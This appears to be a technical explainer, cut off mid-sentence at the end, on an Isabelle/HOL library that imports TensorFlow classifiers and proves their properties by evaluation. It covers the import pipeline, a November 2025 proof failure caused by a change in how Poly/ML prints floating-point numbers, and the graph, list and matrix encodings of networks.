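# Importing TensorFlow classifiers into Isabelle/HOL and proving their properties by evaluation

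## Trained classifiers, proof assistants and the Isabelle project that joins them

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes. For example, it might take a picture of a digit and return one of the ten digits. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. People usually check such a network by trying it on more examples. Formal verification goes further by proving a precisely stated property of the network as a theorem.

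Achim Brucker and Amy Stell, computer scientists at the University of Exeter, have built a system for proving properties of trained neural networks in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of the definitions and proofs people write in its formal language. (HOL stands for higher-order logic, the logic it uses.) The system imports a network trained with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and defines it in Isabelle as a mathematical function. The user can then prove theorems about that function, often by running it.

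### Feedforward classifiers

The building block of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. A unit receives numbers x₁, …, xₘ, multiplies each by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products and a constant β, the bias, and passes the sum through a function φ, the activation function:

y = φ(β + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

Suppose a unit has four inputs, the weights 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a bias of −5. Its activation function is the binary step, which gives 0 for values up to and including 0, and 1 for larger values. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 5. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the weighted sum is 6, adding the bias gives 1, and the output is 1. For 1, 0, 0, 0, the sum is 2, adding the bias gives −3, and the output is 0.

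A feedforward network is a collection of such units whose connections form no loops. Brucker and Stell (2026) give the textbook definition in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, the document that accompanies their library. They define the network as a directed acyclic graph with neurons as its nodes and a weight on every edge. Values so pass through the network once, from input to output, and the network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers.

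Units usually come in layers. The input layer only holds the data, the output layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and any layers in between are called hidden layers. In a dense layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer, adds its bias and applies the activation function. A dense layer of n units that receives m values therefore has m·n weights and n biases.

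In a small example from the project, Brucker and Stell trained a network to decide whether a greyscale image of 2×2 pixels contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. The network has four inputs, one per pixel, with values from 0.0 for white to 1.0 for black. Its hidden dense layer has 16 units and uses the binary step as its activation function. The output layer has three units, one per class, and uses the identity φ(v) = v. The hidden layer has 80 parameters and the output layer has 51, for a total of 131.

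The choice of φ affects both what a network can compute and how hard it is to prove anything about it. If every unit uses the identity, the network can do no more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. Non-linear functions prevent this. Two common ones are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(v) = max(0, v), and the sigmoid, φ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A prover can deal with the step function and ReLU by splitting into cases and doing exact arithmetic on fractions. The exponential in the sigmoid is less convenient, because its value at any fraction other than 0 is irrational. For such functions, Brucker and Stell also define variants that replace the exponential with the first few terms of its Taylor series.

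Softmax, which is common in output layers, does not quite fit the formula for a single unit because each output depends on the whole layer. It divides eᵛ for each unit by the sum of these values over all the units, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest output. Softmax does not change this prediction, because it preserves the order of the values.

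The line classifier gets every black line right. It is also easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that the network nevertheless misclassifies. Brucker and Stell show an image that a human would very likely call "no line" and that their network calls a horizontal line, although its upper right pixel has a value of only 0.05. (The exact formula they later prove for the line network in the library gives a slightly wider margin. By that formula, if the other three pixels are pure black or white, the remaining one must move by at least 1/16, or 0.0625, from black or white before the answer can change. The picture may come from another training run.)

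In larger networks the same weakness has worse consequences. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the observation to work by Szegedy and others on imperceptible changes to an image's pixels, and give the example of a car's vision unit failing to recognise pedestrians. At the start of 2025 they still considered the problem unsolved. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case variants of the training data to the training set, was a partial remedy.

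### Why the authors wanted a formal definition

Some industries require more evidence than good test results for critical software. EN 50128 is a European standard for railway control and protection software, and the Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating IT security. According to Brucker and Stell, the highest assurance levels of both require a formal specification of the system, so that formal verification is possible, and developers must be able to trace each requirement from its first statement to the test cases they run on the implementation.

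The tools for this kind of certification start from program code that people can read. Trained networks of the same kind all share the same few lines of code for multiplication and addition, and everything specific to the task is in the numbers. Nobody can find the concept of a horizontal line by reading 131 weights and biases. In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) write that verification usually relies on a formal specification, such as source code in a language with a formal semantics, and that a neural network does not have one.

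Importing a network into Isabelle produces a specification in the sense of an exact definition of what the network computes, but not in the sense of a statement of what it should compute. For many of the tasks people give to neural networks, no complete statement of the second kind exists. People train networks to recognize a 7, for example, largely because no one can write down a formula for "looks like a 7".

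What people can write down are partial requirements. Robustness is the standard one. In the version that Cordeiro and colleagues give, a network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and the double bars measure distance. In words, inputs close to x̂ have outputs close to f(x̂). The statement covers infinitely many inputs, most of which appear in no data set, so testing alone cannot establish it. Other requirements come from the application. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, the engineers behind a well-known benchmark wrote nine, one of which is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

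A proof assistant is a less obvious choice for this job than a dedicated neural-network verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen such verifiers, including Marabou and αβ-CROWN. They take conditions on a network's inputs and outputs and either find a counterexample or report that there is none. They are complex programs optimised for speed, and anyone who relies on a report of no counterexample must trust the verifier, unless it also produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The verifiers also read networks in ONNX, an exchange format that has no formal semantics, and the translation into it is largely manual and unverified. The usual query language can refer to only one network at a time.

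Isabelle has a smaller trusted part and uses the language of ordinary mathematics, so a user can state that two networks agree or that a larger system containing a network is safe. However, it is slower and more limited in what it can handle. Cordeiro and colleagues list the Isabelle work beside similar efforts in other proof assistants, including Imandra and Coq, and remark that this research has so far developed in isolation from the mainstream verifiers.

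### What Isabelle guarantees

Confidence in an Isabelle theorem depends on the kernel, the only part of the program that can create theorems, which is kept small. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), which also combines Isabelle with neural networks, explains that theorems have their own data type, and that the only way to build a value of that type is to apply the logic's inference rules, starting from a few axioms. The rest of Isabelle, including the procedures that search for proofs, must use these rules to create a theorem, so a bug in a search procedure can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

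The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what its author intended. If the import swapped two weights, Isabelle would accept correct proofs about the wrong network. A theorem about the function in Isabelle also may not hold for the TensorFlow program, because the function uses exact real numbers and the program uses 32-bit approximations of them.

Many of the project's proofs consist of running the network, which Isabelle does by means of code equations. A code equation is a proved equation that Isabelle uses as a clause of a program, from left to right. For example, the library defines ReLU as the function that takes v to max 0 v. With that definition as a code equation, Isabelle can replace "relu (−3)" by "max 0 (−3)", then apply the equation for max to get 0. Any proved equation can serve as a code equation, so an author can define a function in whatever way suits the proofs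 and then prove a faster equation for running it. The import command marks the definitions it creates as code equations, so a network is executable as soon as it is in Isabelle.

Isabelle can generate programs in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell and Scala from the same equations. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), which trains networks with code from Isabelle, notes that the generated program can be expected to respect the proved theorems except in implementation details, such as using floating-point numbers in place of reals.

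An oracle is a procedure outside the kernel whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems without deriving them step by step. Isabelle marks every such theorem and anything proved from it, so a reader can list the oracles behind any result. The best-known oracle is the command "sorry", which lets an author skip a proof and still use the statement. Two of the three evaluation methods in this project, normalization by evaluation and generated-code execution, are also oracles. Anyone who uses them must trust more software than the kernel, but doesn't have to build a proof of every arithmetical step.

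### The project and its example networks

Brucker and Stell first presented the work in a paper at the Formal Methods conference in Lübeck in March 2023, with a prototype that could already import networks from TensorFlow. A grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council supported it. In 2024 they published a formal theory of interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and the neural-network library now builds on it. Stell submitted her doctoral thesis, supervised by Brucker, in July 2025. Brucker reports in *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!* that she passed the examination with minor corrections. *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (Stell, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method, with three ways of representing a network and three of verifying it.

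Brucker and Stell (2025) published the library in November 2025 as *Formalizing Neural Networks*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). The AFP is a refereed public collection of Isabelle developments, and its maintainers recheck the entries as Isabelle changes, so the proofs have to keep working. Brucker and Stell have continued to revise the entry in 2026, with one version dated 10 April.

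The project uses three small networks as examples. The 2023 paper demonstrates the method on a classifier for the digits of a dot-matrix display. The AFP entry contains the line classifier, with layers of 4, 16 and 3 units, and a smaller network called "compass". The compass network takes a 3×3-pixel picture of an arrow as input, and its four outputs stand for northwest, northeast, southeast and southwest. In the northwest picture, the top row is full, the middle row has its first two pixels set, and the bottom row has only its corners set. The network has a dense hidden layer of three units and a dense output layer, with 46 parameters in total. Both layers use the identity as their activation function, so each output is a weighted sum of the nine pixels plus a constant.

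## Exporting a network from TensorFlow and importing it into Isabelle

A network such as compass is first written in Python using Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks layer by layer. Once the network is trained, a converter saves it in the file format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. A single Isabelle command then reads the saved files and defines the network in the logic. Brucker and Stell wrote the code for this command in ML, Isabelle's implementation language, and it has not been proved correct. Isabelle checks some of its output, but the user has to trust the rest.

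### Training and saving

*Theory NN_Manual*, the library's manual in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has an example with two inputs and a single dense unit. The script trains the unit to compute the logical function NOR, which is 1 when both inputs are 0 and 0 otherwise. It makes 7,500 passes over the four combinations of 0 and 1, then calls `save_keras_model`, a function in the Python package for TensorFlow.js.

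The converter writes the network's structure to a JSON file and its trained weights and biases to a binary file. JSON is a common text format for nested lists and named fields. The JSON file also records how Keras trained the network, and its `weightsManifest` field gives the name of the binary file and describes the arrays in it.

For a network shaped like the NOR example, the manifest lists two arrays. `dense/kernel`, Keras's name for the weights of a dense layer, has shape [2, 1], and `dense/bias` has shape [1]. Both hold float32 numbers, which take four bytes each, so the binary file for these three numbers is 12 bytes long. It stores the numbers in the manifest's order, each with its least significant byte first ("little-endian"). At four bytes each, the 46 parameters of compass take up 184 bytes.

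*Theory TensorFlow_Import* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, the part of the library that reads these files, gives the decoded values for a file of this shape: weights of about −4.7319 and −4.6107, and a bias of about 2.2737. These values fit the NOR example well. Its activation function, hard_sigmoid, gives 0 for v below −2.5, 1 for v above 2.5, and 0.2v + 0.5 in between. The output is therefore 0.955 for the input (0, 0), 0.033 for (0, 1), 0.008 for (1, 0), and exactly 0 for (1, 1).

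The binary file contains only these bytes, with no labels or separators. A program that read the arrays in the wrong order, or the bytes of each number backwards, would still get a number for every weight.

### From files to definitions

The Isabelle command is `import_TensorFlow`. In a theory, as Isabelle calls its source files, it looks like this:

```
import_TensorFlow compass file "model/model.json" as seq_layer_list
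```

The user chooses the name, here "compass". The word after "as" selects the encoding, which is the kind of mathematical object that will represent the network. The manual lists `json`, `digraph`, `digraph_single` and `seq_layer`, but the example theories use `seq_layer_list` and `seq_layer_matrix` instead of `seq_layer`.

The command first looks up the encoder, the ML function for the chosen encoding, and stops with an error if there is none. It then parses the JSON file into a tree of objects, lists, numbers and strings, using Nano JSON, an earlier AFP entry by Brucker for working with JSON data in Isabelle.

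Next, the function `transform_json` decodes the binary file, which must be in the same directory, and replaces the manifest's shapes in the tree with the decoded numbers. In the small example, the entry [2, 1] for the weights becomes a list of two rows with one number each. The tree now contains the whole network, and the command passes it to the encoder.

The next step depends on the encoding. With `json`, the default if the user leaves out the "as" part, the encoder turns the tree into a constant of the logic. This constant is data and cannot be applied to an input. For compass, it fills about four printed pages and includes the Keras version (2.10.0), the loss function and the learning rate, which appears as the real number 1/1000.

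The other encoders produce a network that can be run. The function `convert_layers` first reduces the tree to a list of layers, keeping each layer's name, type, number of units, activation function, biases and weights. Each encoder then writes these as terms of higher-order logic, defines constants for them and for the network, and proves that the network is well formed.

The Keras file for compass has an input layer and two dense layers. The importer adds a fourth layer, named OUTPUT, to the list in Isabelle. The weights also have to be transposed. Keras stores the weights of the first dense layer as nine rows of three numbers, one row per input, but the list encoding has one list per unit, so it needs three lists of nine numbers.

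Users can add new encodings without changing this machinery. An encoder is an ML function of a fixed type. Once its author registers it under a name, that name can be used after "as". The library's own `json` encoder is registered the same way.

A second command, `import_data_file`, reads test or training data from a plain text file containing a two-dimensional array of numbers, such as NumPy's `savetxt` produces. It defines a constant whose value is the corresponding list of lists of reals. Its short ML implementation splits each line at the spaces, reads each piece as a decimal number and reports an error if a piece is not a number. Brucker and Stell use the command to import inputs together with the outputs that TensorFlow computed for them, so that they can compare TensorFlow and Isabelle.

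### Weights as decimal fractions

Since the network in Isabelle works with exact real numbers, every float32 weight has to become one at some point. The importer does this by way of decimal notation. ML converts the four bytes to a sign, a list of decimal digits d₁ … dₙ and an exponent e, which together stand for

±0.d₁d₂…dₙ × 10ᵉ.

The ML records for neurons and edges in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NN_Digraph_Main* keep the weights and biases in this form. Nano JSON does the last conversion. In the Archive of Formal Proofs' *File ‹Nano_JSON_Type.ML›*, the digits, read as one whole number, become the numerator of a fraction whose denominator is 10ⁿ⁻ᵉ, where n is the number of digits and e is the exponent. For instance, the first bias of compass has the seven digits 7082077 and the exponent −2, so the denominator is 10⁹ and the bias becomes 7082077/10⁹, or 0.007082077. The code rejects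 infinity and NaN, the value that floating-point arithmetic uses for undefined results, so a network whose training ended in such values cannot be imported.

Converting through decimals loses some accuracy. Higher-order logic could represent any finite float32 number exactly, because each is an integer times a power of two, but the decimal that ML produces is usually only an approximation.

The imported file for compass shows the difference because it contains the parameters of the second dense layer twice. Keras wrote them into the JSON text as the layer's initial values, with about 16 digits, and they appear again among the trained parameters in the binary file. The layer's first bias is 4792080223560333/10¹⁶ among the initial values and 47920802/10⁸ among the trained parameters. Both are decimal forms of the same float32 number, and the network in Isabelle uses the shorter one.

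### Supported layers and activation functions

The importer supports three types of layer: input, dense and output. It has no type for convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, or for pooling or recurrent layers. The layer datatype in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NN_Layers* also has an activation layer, which applies a function without any weights.

The choice of activation functions is much wider. The importer lists 18, and Brucker and Stell match 13 of them to functions that TensorFlow 2.8.0 provides under a name of its own:

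| Name in TensorFlow | Definition in Isabelle |
|---|---|
| linear | v |
| softsign | v / (abs(v) + 1) |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ) |
| swish | v · sigmoid(v) |
| tanh | sinh(v) / cosh(v) |
| relu, with default parameters | max(0, v) |
| gelu, approximate version | 0.5 · v · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (v + 0.044715 · v³))) |
| softplus | ln(1 + eᵛ) |
| elu | v if v > 0, otherwise α · (eᵛ − 1) |
| selu | 1.05070098 · v if v > 0, otherwise 1.05070098 · 1.67326324 · (eᵛ − 1) |
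| exponential | eᵛ |
| hard_sigmoid | 0 if v < −2.5, 1 if v > 2.5, otherwise 0.2 · v + 0.5 |
| softmax | eᵛ divided by the sum of eᵛ over the layer |

The remaining five are the binary step, the sign function, a version of ReLU with adjustable parameters, and Taylor approximations of sigmoid and softmax. The exact version of gelu is missing because it needs the error function from statistics, which another AFP entry defines but the library does not load.

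The JSON file gives only the name of an activation function, such as "linear", not its formula. Brucker and Stell therefore matched the two columns of the table by reading TensorFlow's documentation, and they have not proved that the match is correct. If a later version of Keras used an old name for a new function, the import would still succeed, but Isabelle would define the old function.

### What Isabelle proves about the result

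The importer cannot make Isabelle inconsistent by misreading a file, because it introduces the network using Isabelle's ordinary definitions, which only name things the logic can already express.

The encoder then proves that the network meets the requirements of its encoding. In the list encoding, the first layer must be an input layer and the last an output layer, with only dense or activation layers between them. Each activation function must return as many values as it receives, and the sizes of neighbouring layers must be compatible. After this proof, all the general theorems about well-formed networks apply. One of them implies that the compass network returns a result exactly when its input has nine entries.

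By default, these proofs use normalization by evaluation, which is an oracle. The setting `nn_proof_mode` can change the method or skip the proofs. Whatever the method, the proofs don't check that the weights have the right values, because well-formedness hardly depends on those values. For example, if a layer has as many inputs as units and a bug swaps the rows and columns of its weights, all the sizes still fit and the proof succeeds. The proof also succeeds if the decoder reads the bytes in the wrong order or the importer picks the wrong activation function from its list.

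A user who wants to apply a theorem to the trained network must therefore trust the TensorFlow.js converter, the JSON parser, the decoder, the conversion to fractions and the encoder. The user must also trust Poly/ML, the compiler and runtime system that Isabelle runs on. It supplies the functions that convert bytes to floating-point numbers and those numbers to decimal digits.

Brucker and Stell test the chain in two ways. They check that the imported network's outputs match TensorFlow's to within a small tolerance. They also wrote out the compass network by hand as a graph with 20 vertices and 43 edges, entering each edge's weight as a fraction. Isabelle then proves that the imported graph and the hand-written one are equal, first the vertices, then the edges, and finally the complete networks. This second test has no tolerance, so the proof fails if a single weight differs in its last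 digit.

### The failure of November 2025

It failed within weeks of the library's publication. On 19 November 2025, Lawrence Paulson (2025), who created Isabelle, called the library "badly broken" in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, a thread on the Isabelle developers' mailing list. He had traced the problem to a proof that compares a generated construction with an explicit one. The two should have been literally identical but weren't. He wanted the authors to explain the failure and make the proof more robust.

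Brucker (2025) replied that the cause was a difference between the Poly/ML in Isabelle 2025 and the one in the current development version. When Brucker gave both versions the four bytes C5 10 E8 3B, which are the first bias of compass, the older one returned 0.007082077209 and the newer one returned 0.007082077.

Paulson was not satisfied. He was surprised that the meaning of a bit pattern could change from one year to the next when an established standard defines it, and he asked, "How do we know it won't change again?"

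The meaning of the bits had in fact stayed the same, as a calculation by hand confirms. In little-endian order the last byte comes first, so the number is 3BE810C5 in hexadecimal. Its 32 bits consist of a sign bit, eight bits for the exponent and 23 bits for the fraction. Here the sign bit is 0, for a positive number, the exponent field E is 119 and the fraction field F is 6,820,037. For ordinary numbers, meaning all except zero, infinity, NaN and the very smallest ones, the standard defines the value as (2²³ + F) · 2ᴱ⁻¹⁵⁰. This gives

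(8,388,608 + 6,820,037) · 2⁻³¹ = 15,208,645 / 2³¹ = 0.0070820772089064121246337890625.

In this range, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2⁻³¹, or about 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, apart. The new decimal, 0.007082077, is about 2.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ below the exact value, and the old decimal, 0.007082077209, is closer to it. Both errors are less than half that spacing (about 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰), so converting either decimal back to float32 gives the original four bytes.

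Peter Lammich (2025), in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, reached this conclusion after a quick check in Java: only the printing of the number had changed. Brucker (2025), in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, agreed and decoded the exact value by hand. (The digits in that message are right, but a zero is missing after the decimal point.)

The likely reason is a change in Poly/ML 5.9.2, which Isabelle had adopted in October. In the release note, David Matthews, the developer of Poly/ML, wrote that the biggest change was probably in the conversion of floating-point numbers to strings and digit sequences. A new algorithm called Ryu had replaced the old code. Ryu produces the shortest decimal that still identifies the number. Many of the imported weights had 16 or 17 digits before and now have seven to nine.

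The importer builds its fractions from the printed decimal digits, so a change in how Poly/ML prints numbers changes the imported network. In Isabelle, the first bias of compass was 7082077208906412/10¹⁸ under the old Poly/ML and 7082077/10⁹ under the new one. The hand-written copy still had the old fractions, so Isabelle correctly rejected the claim that the two networks were equal.

Makarius (2025), in *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, asked whether someone who understood the details could check if Poly/ML had become more or less correct. The shorter decimal is fine for printing a float32 number but worse as a source of exact real numbers, because the old fraction was within about 10⁻¹⁹ of the trained bias and the new one is off by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In practice this hardly matters for compass. The largest weight from that unit to an output is about 2.4 in absolute value, so the error in this bias changes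 no output by more than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Brucker considered the new behaviour acceptable because a float32 number is only accurate to seven or eight decimal digits. In Brucker's account, the failed proof had served its purpose as a regression test, an "early warning for subtle changes that otherwise would go undetected". This seems fair, since the comparisons with TensorFlow's outputs allow for differences of at least 10⁻⁶ and still hold with the new fractions, so the change could easily have gone unnoticed without the proof.

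The repair put the new values into the hand-written copy. In the version of April 2026, both the imported network and the copy have 7082077/10⁹ as their first bias, and the proof of equality works again. But this does not answer Paulson's question. The importer still depends on how Poly/ML prints numbers, and if that changes again, the weights will change too. Because the copy was updated to match the import, the equality proof can reveal that the importer's behaviour has changed since then, but it is much weaker evidence that the decoder produced the right numbers to begin with. There is better evidence for this one bias, since Brucker and Lammich both checked the bytes by other means.

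Exact decoding would remove the dependence on printing. TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, has a theorem for this. The theorem, in LeanDojo's *Decoding mkBits back to reals*, gives the real number that each finite float32 bit pattern represents, using the same formula as in the calculation above. An importer built on such a theorem would give compass the bias 15208645/2³¹ under every version of the compiler. In the Isabelle thread, Paulson wondered whether anyone had formalised a correct algorithm for the opposite direction, from floating-point numbers to decimals. Lammich remembered a talk on the subject but could not find a paper.

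Only the graph version of compass has this safeguard. The theories for the list and matrix encodings also contain a hand-written compass network, but its weights differ from those of the imported one. The biases of its hidden layer are about 0.0915, −0.0960 and 0.0784, whereas the imported network has 0.0071, 0.1075 and −0.0157. The hand-written versions probably come from another training run. Isabelle proves that they are well formed, but neither theory has a lemma that equates them with the import, and such a lemma would be false. Brucker and Stell recommend the list encoding for most verification work, yet the evidence there that the weights were imported correctly comes from comparing the network's outputs with TensorFlow's.

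## Choosing an encoding: graph, lists or matrices

A user can import a network as a graph of neurons or as a sequence of layers whose weights are either lists or matrices. This choice affects which theorems apply to the network and how much work the later proofs take. Brucker and Stell recommend lists for verifying a particular trained network and matrices for proofs that cover many networks at once.

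### The digraph encoding

The digraph encoding is closest to the textbook picture of a network and builds on an existing AFP library for directed graphs. Each vertex is an input, an output or a neuron, and has an identifying number. A neuron also has an activation function and a bias. Each edge has a weight, a source and a target.

In this encoding, compass has nine input vertices, seven neurons and four output vertices. Of its 43 edges, 27 run from the pixels to the hidden neurons and 12 from the hidden neurons to the second dense layer. The remaining four have weight 1 and connect that layer to the output vertices.

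The requirements for such a graph are stated in a locale, which lets Isabelle users prove theorems from a set of assumptions once and reuse them for anything that meets those assumptions. No edge may lead from a vertex to itself, no two edges may have the same source and target, and no two vertices may share a number. The numbers must also increase along every edge, which rules out cycles. Brucker and Stell remark that this condition is not strictly necessary but makes it easier to prove that the prediction function terminates.

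That function assigns a value to each edge. If an edge of weight w leaves an input with value x, its value is w·x. If it leaves a neuron with activation function φ and bias β, its value is

w · φ(β + the sum of the values of all edges entering the neuron).

To compute an output, the function starts at the edge into the output vertex and works backwards. It stores no intermediate results, so for the four outputs of compass it computes every hidden neuron four times, whereas the layer encodings compute each neuron once. The repetition grows with depth. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ten outputs, the function would compute each neuron in the first hidden layer 1,000 times.

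The function also accepts inputs with missing values. If a pixel has no value, the edge from it returns an error, which the next neuron counts as 0. A picture with only eight pixels therefore gets the same answer as a nine-pixel picture whose last pixel is 0.

This version cannot express softmax, because each of its activation functions takes a single number and softmax needs the values of a whole layer. The import option for this version is `digraph_single`. The plain `digraph` option also produces a graph, but in the February 2026 version of the library its prediction function is a placeholder that returns an error for every input.

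Most of the theorems about graphs concern their structure. Brucker and Stell prove that a graph still meets the requirements after a user adds or removes a vertex or an edge, or changes a weight, a bias or an activation function. The operation for adding an edge guarantees this by returning the graph unchanged if the new edge would violate a requirement. Any list of edges therefore yields a well-formed graph, but an edge with a wrong number can be dropped without an error message.

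### Layers as lists

The list and matrix encodings share most of their definitions. In both, a network consists of a sequence of layers and a table that maps the names of activation functions to the functions. Every layer has a name and a number of units. Activation and dense layers also have the name of an activation function, and dense layers have biases and weights as well.

In the list encoding, the biases of a dense layer are a list of numbers and the weights are a list of rows, one for each unit. The functions in the table take the values of a whole layer and return a list, so the table can hold softmax as well as ReLU. Users can also add their own functions to the table, so the encoding doesn't need a counterpart to Lambda, TensorFlow's layer type for custom functions.

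Suppose a dense layer has n units and receives the values x₁, …, xₘ. The list encoding computes its output in four steps:

1. It pairs the inputs with the weights of each unit. For unit i, this gives the pairs (x₁, wᵢ₁), …, (xₘ, wᵢₘ).
2. It multiplies the two numbers in each pair and adds up the products, which gives one sum sᵢ per unit.
3. It adds the biases, which gives the list s₁ + β₁, …, sₙ + βₙ.
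4. It looks up the activation function in the table and applies it to this list.

(The library's commentary also mentions transposing the weights before the pairing. The definition has no such step and doesn't need one, because the importer has already put the weights into rows.)

An activation layer performs only the fourth step, and input and output layers return their values unchanged. Isabelle computes a network's prediction by going through the layers from left to right and passing each layer's result to the next.

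The pairing in the first step uses the standard list function `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list. On its own, `zip` would accept an input of the wrong length and ignore the leftover elements. The prediction function therefore checks the sizes before computing anything. It returns `Some y`, where `y` is the list of outputs, or `None` if there is no valid output. Once a layer returns `None`, all later layers do too.

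The check is a predicate called `layer_consistent`. It takes the network, the number k of values that arrive at a layer, and the layer, and it requires the following:

| Type of layer | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Input or output | The layer has k units, and k is positive. |
| Activation | The layer has k units, k is positive, and the table contains its activation function. |
| Dense | The number of units and k are both positive. The layer has one bias and one row of weights per unit, and every row has exactly k weights. The table contains its activation function. |

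A second predicate, `layers_consistent`, applies this test to each layer in turn. After each layer, k becomes that layer's number of units. For compass, the four layers receive 9, 9, 3 and 4 values. The first dense layer must therefore have three rows of nine weights, and the second four rows of three.

The locale for the list encoding collects the requirements that the importer proves for each network. Its five assumptions are that the first layer is an input layer, the last is an output layer, all layers in between are dense or activation layers, the activation functions preserve list length, and the layers are consistent when k starts as the number of units in the input layer.

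The assumption about activation functions is necessary because `layer_consistent` checks only the numbers of units and weights. A layer whose activation function dropped a value would pass this check, and the next layer would receive too few values.

The main theorem in this locale is that the network returns a result exactly when the length of the input equals the number of units in the input layer. A companion lemma, `img_length`, is apparently meant to state that every result has as many entries as the output layer has units. In the February 2026 version, however, the lemma puts "there is a y such that" before an implication where it needs "for every y". Any y that is not the network's output makes the implication true, so the lemma does not constrain the actual output. The intended statement is still correct, because it follows from another lemma, which states that any result of an output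 layer has as many entries as the layer has units.

The size checks have a cost. To confirm that every row has k weights, Isabelle must walk through all the rows, and it does so again for each new input although the weights never change. Brucker and Stell therefore define a second prediction function that performs the same four steps without any checks and returns a plain list. They prove that, for any network in the locale and any input x of the right length,

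predict(N, x) = Some (predict_unchecked(N, x)).

The proof first shows that the two functions agree on a single consistent layer, then extends this to the whole sequence by induction. The induction needs the assumption about activation functions, because each layer must return a list of the length the next layer expects. The theorem lets a user keep the checked function in statements and use the simpler one for calculation.

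### One forward pass of compass

The northwest picture shows how this works with real weights. Read row by row, its pixels are [1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1]. In the imported network, the first hidden unit has these weights:

[0.6684626, −1.2952799, −0.2857958, 1.7300206, 0.63918763, −1.3919318, −0.45270395, 1.3654941, −0.18450487]

The first step pairs 1 with 0.6684626, 1 with −1.2952799, and so on. The sixth and eighth pixels are 0, so the products add up to the sum of the other seven weights, 0.81938631. Adding the bias, 0.007082077, gives 0.826468387. This value is exact because Isabelle calculates with fractions. The activation function is the identity, so it leaves the value unchanged.

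The other two hidden units work the same way. Rounded to six places, the hidden layer gives:

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819386 | 0.007082 | 0.826468 |
| 2 | 1.069495 | 0.107545 | 1.177040 |
| 3 | 1.686564 | −0.015744 | 1.670820 |

These three values are the input of the second dense layer, which has four rows of three weights. For the northwest unit, the weights are 0.041088365, 0.14860405 and 0.2445593, so the weighted sum is about

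0.826468 · 0.041088 + 1.177040 · 0.148604 + 1.670820 · 0.244559 ≈ 0.033958 + 0.174913 + 0.408615 ≈ 0.617486.

The complete output layer is:

| Class | Direction | Weighted sum | Bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northwest | 0.617486 | 0.479208 | 1.096694 |
| 1 | Northeast | −1.210494 | −0.163645 | −1.374139 |
| 2 | Southeast | −1.451060 | −0.241328 | −1.692388 |
| 3 | Southwest | −0.573020 | −0.305799 | −0.878820 |

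The largest output belongs to class 0, so the network classifies the picture correctly. The outputs are not probabilities, since three of them are negative and their sum is about −2.85.

If someone leaves out the last pixel of the same picture, the size check fails and the checked function returns `None`. The unchecked function drops the ninth weight of every hidden unit and returns about 1.192, −1.569, −2.590 and −0.659, so its answer is still northwest. The digraph encoding returns the same four numbers, with no sign that a pixel was missing.

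### Layers as matrices

The matrix encoding has the same four kinds of layer but stores the biases as a vector and the weights as a matrix. Both types come from Jordan_Normal_Form, an AFP library for linear algebra. There, the dimensions of a matrix are part of its value, not its type, so Isabelle's type checker accepts a product of a vector and a matrix even if their sizes do not match. The matrix encoding therefore needs size checks too.

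Brucker and Stell define the product of a vector v and a matrix A on top of these types. The result has one entry for each column of A, and entry i is the scalar product of column i with v:

(v ∗ A)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ vⱼ

With this product, a dense layer with weights W, biases β and activation function φ takes one line:

v ↦ φ(v ∗ W + β)

The matrix has one row per input and one column per unit, as in Keras, so each unit's weights form a column.

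For the matrix encoding, the consistency predicate requires a dense layer that receives k values to have a bias vector with one entry per unit and a matrix with k rows and one column per unit. It needs no condition on row lengths because a matrix, unlike a list of lists, is always rectangular. The matrix encoding has its own locale with the corresponding five assumptions. It also has an unchecked prediction function and a theorem that this function agrees with the checked one.

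Two functions convert networks between the encodings. The conversion from lists to matrices leaves input and output layers unchanged. For a dense layer, it turns the list of biases into a vector, builds a matrix from the rows of weights and transposes it. It also converts the activation functions, because they act on lists in one encoding and on vectors in the other. The converted function turns its input vector into a list, applies the original function and turns the result back into a vector.

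Converting a consistent network to the other encoding and back returns the original network. This can fail for inconsistent networks. A matrix cannot represent rows of unequal length, so the conversion gives every row the length of the first.

Brucker and Stell also prove that the conversions preserve the locales. If a network meets the five assumptions for lists, its conversion meets the five for matrices, and the same holds in the other direction.

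### Which encodings provably agree

The central theorem about the two layer encodings says that they make the same predictions. It concerns a network N in the list encoding and an input list x, and has two assumptions:

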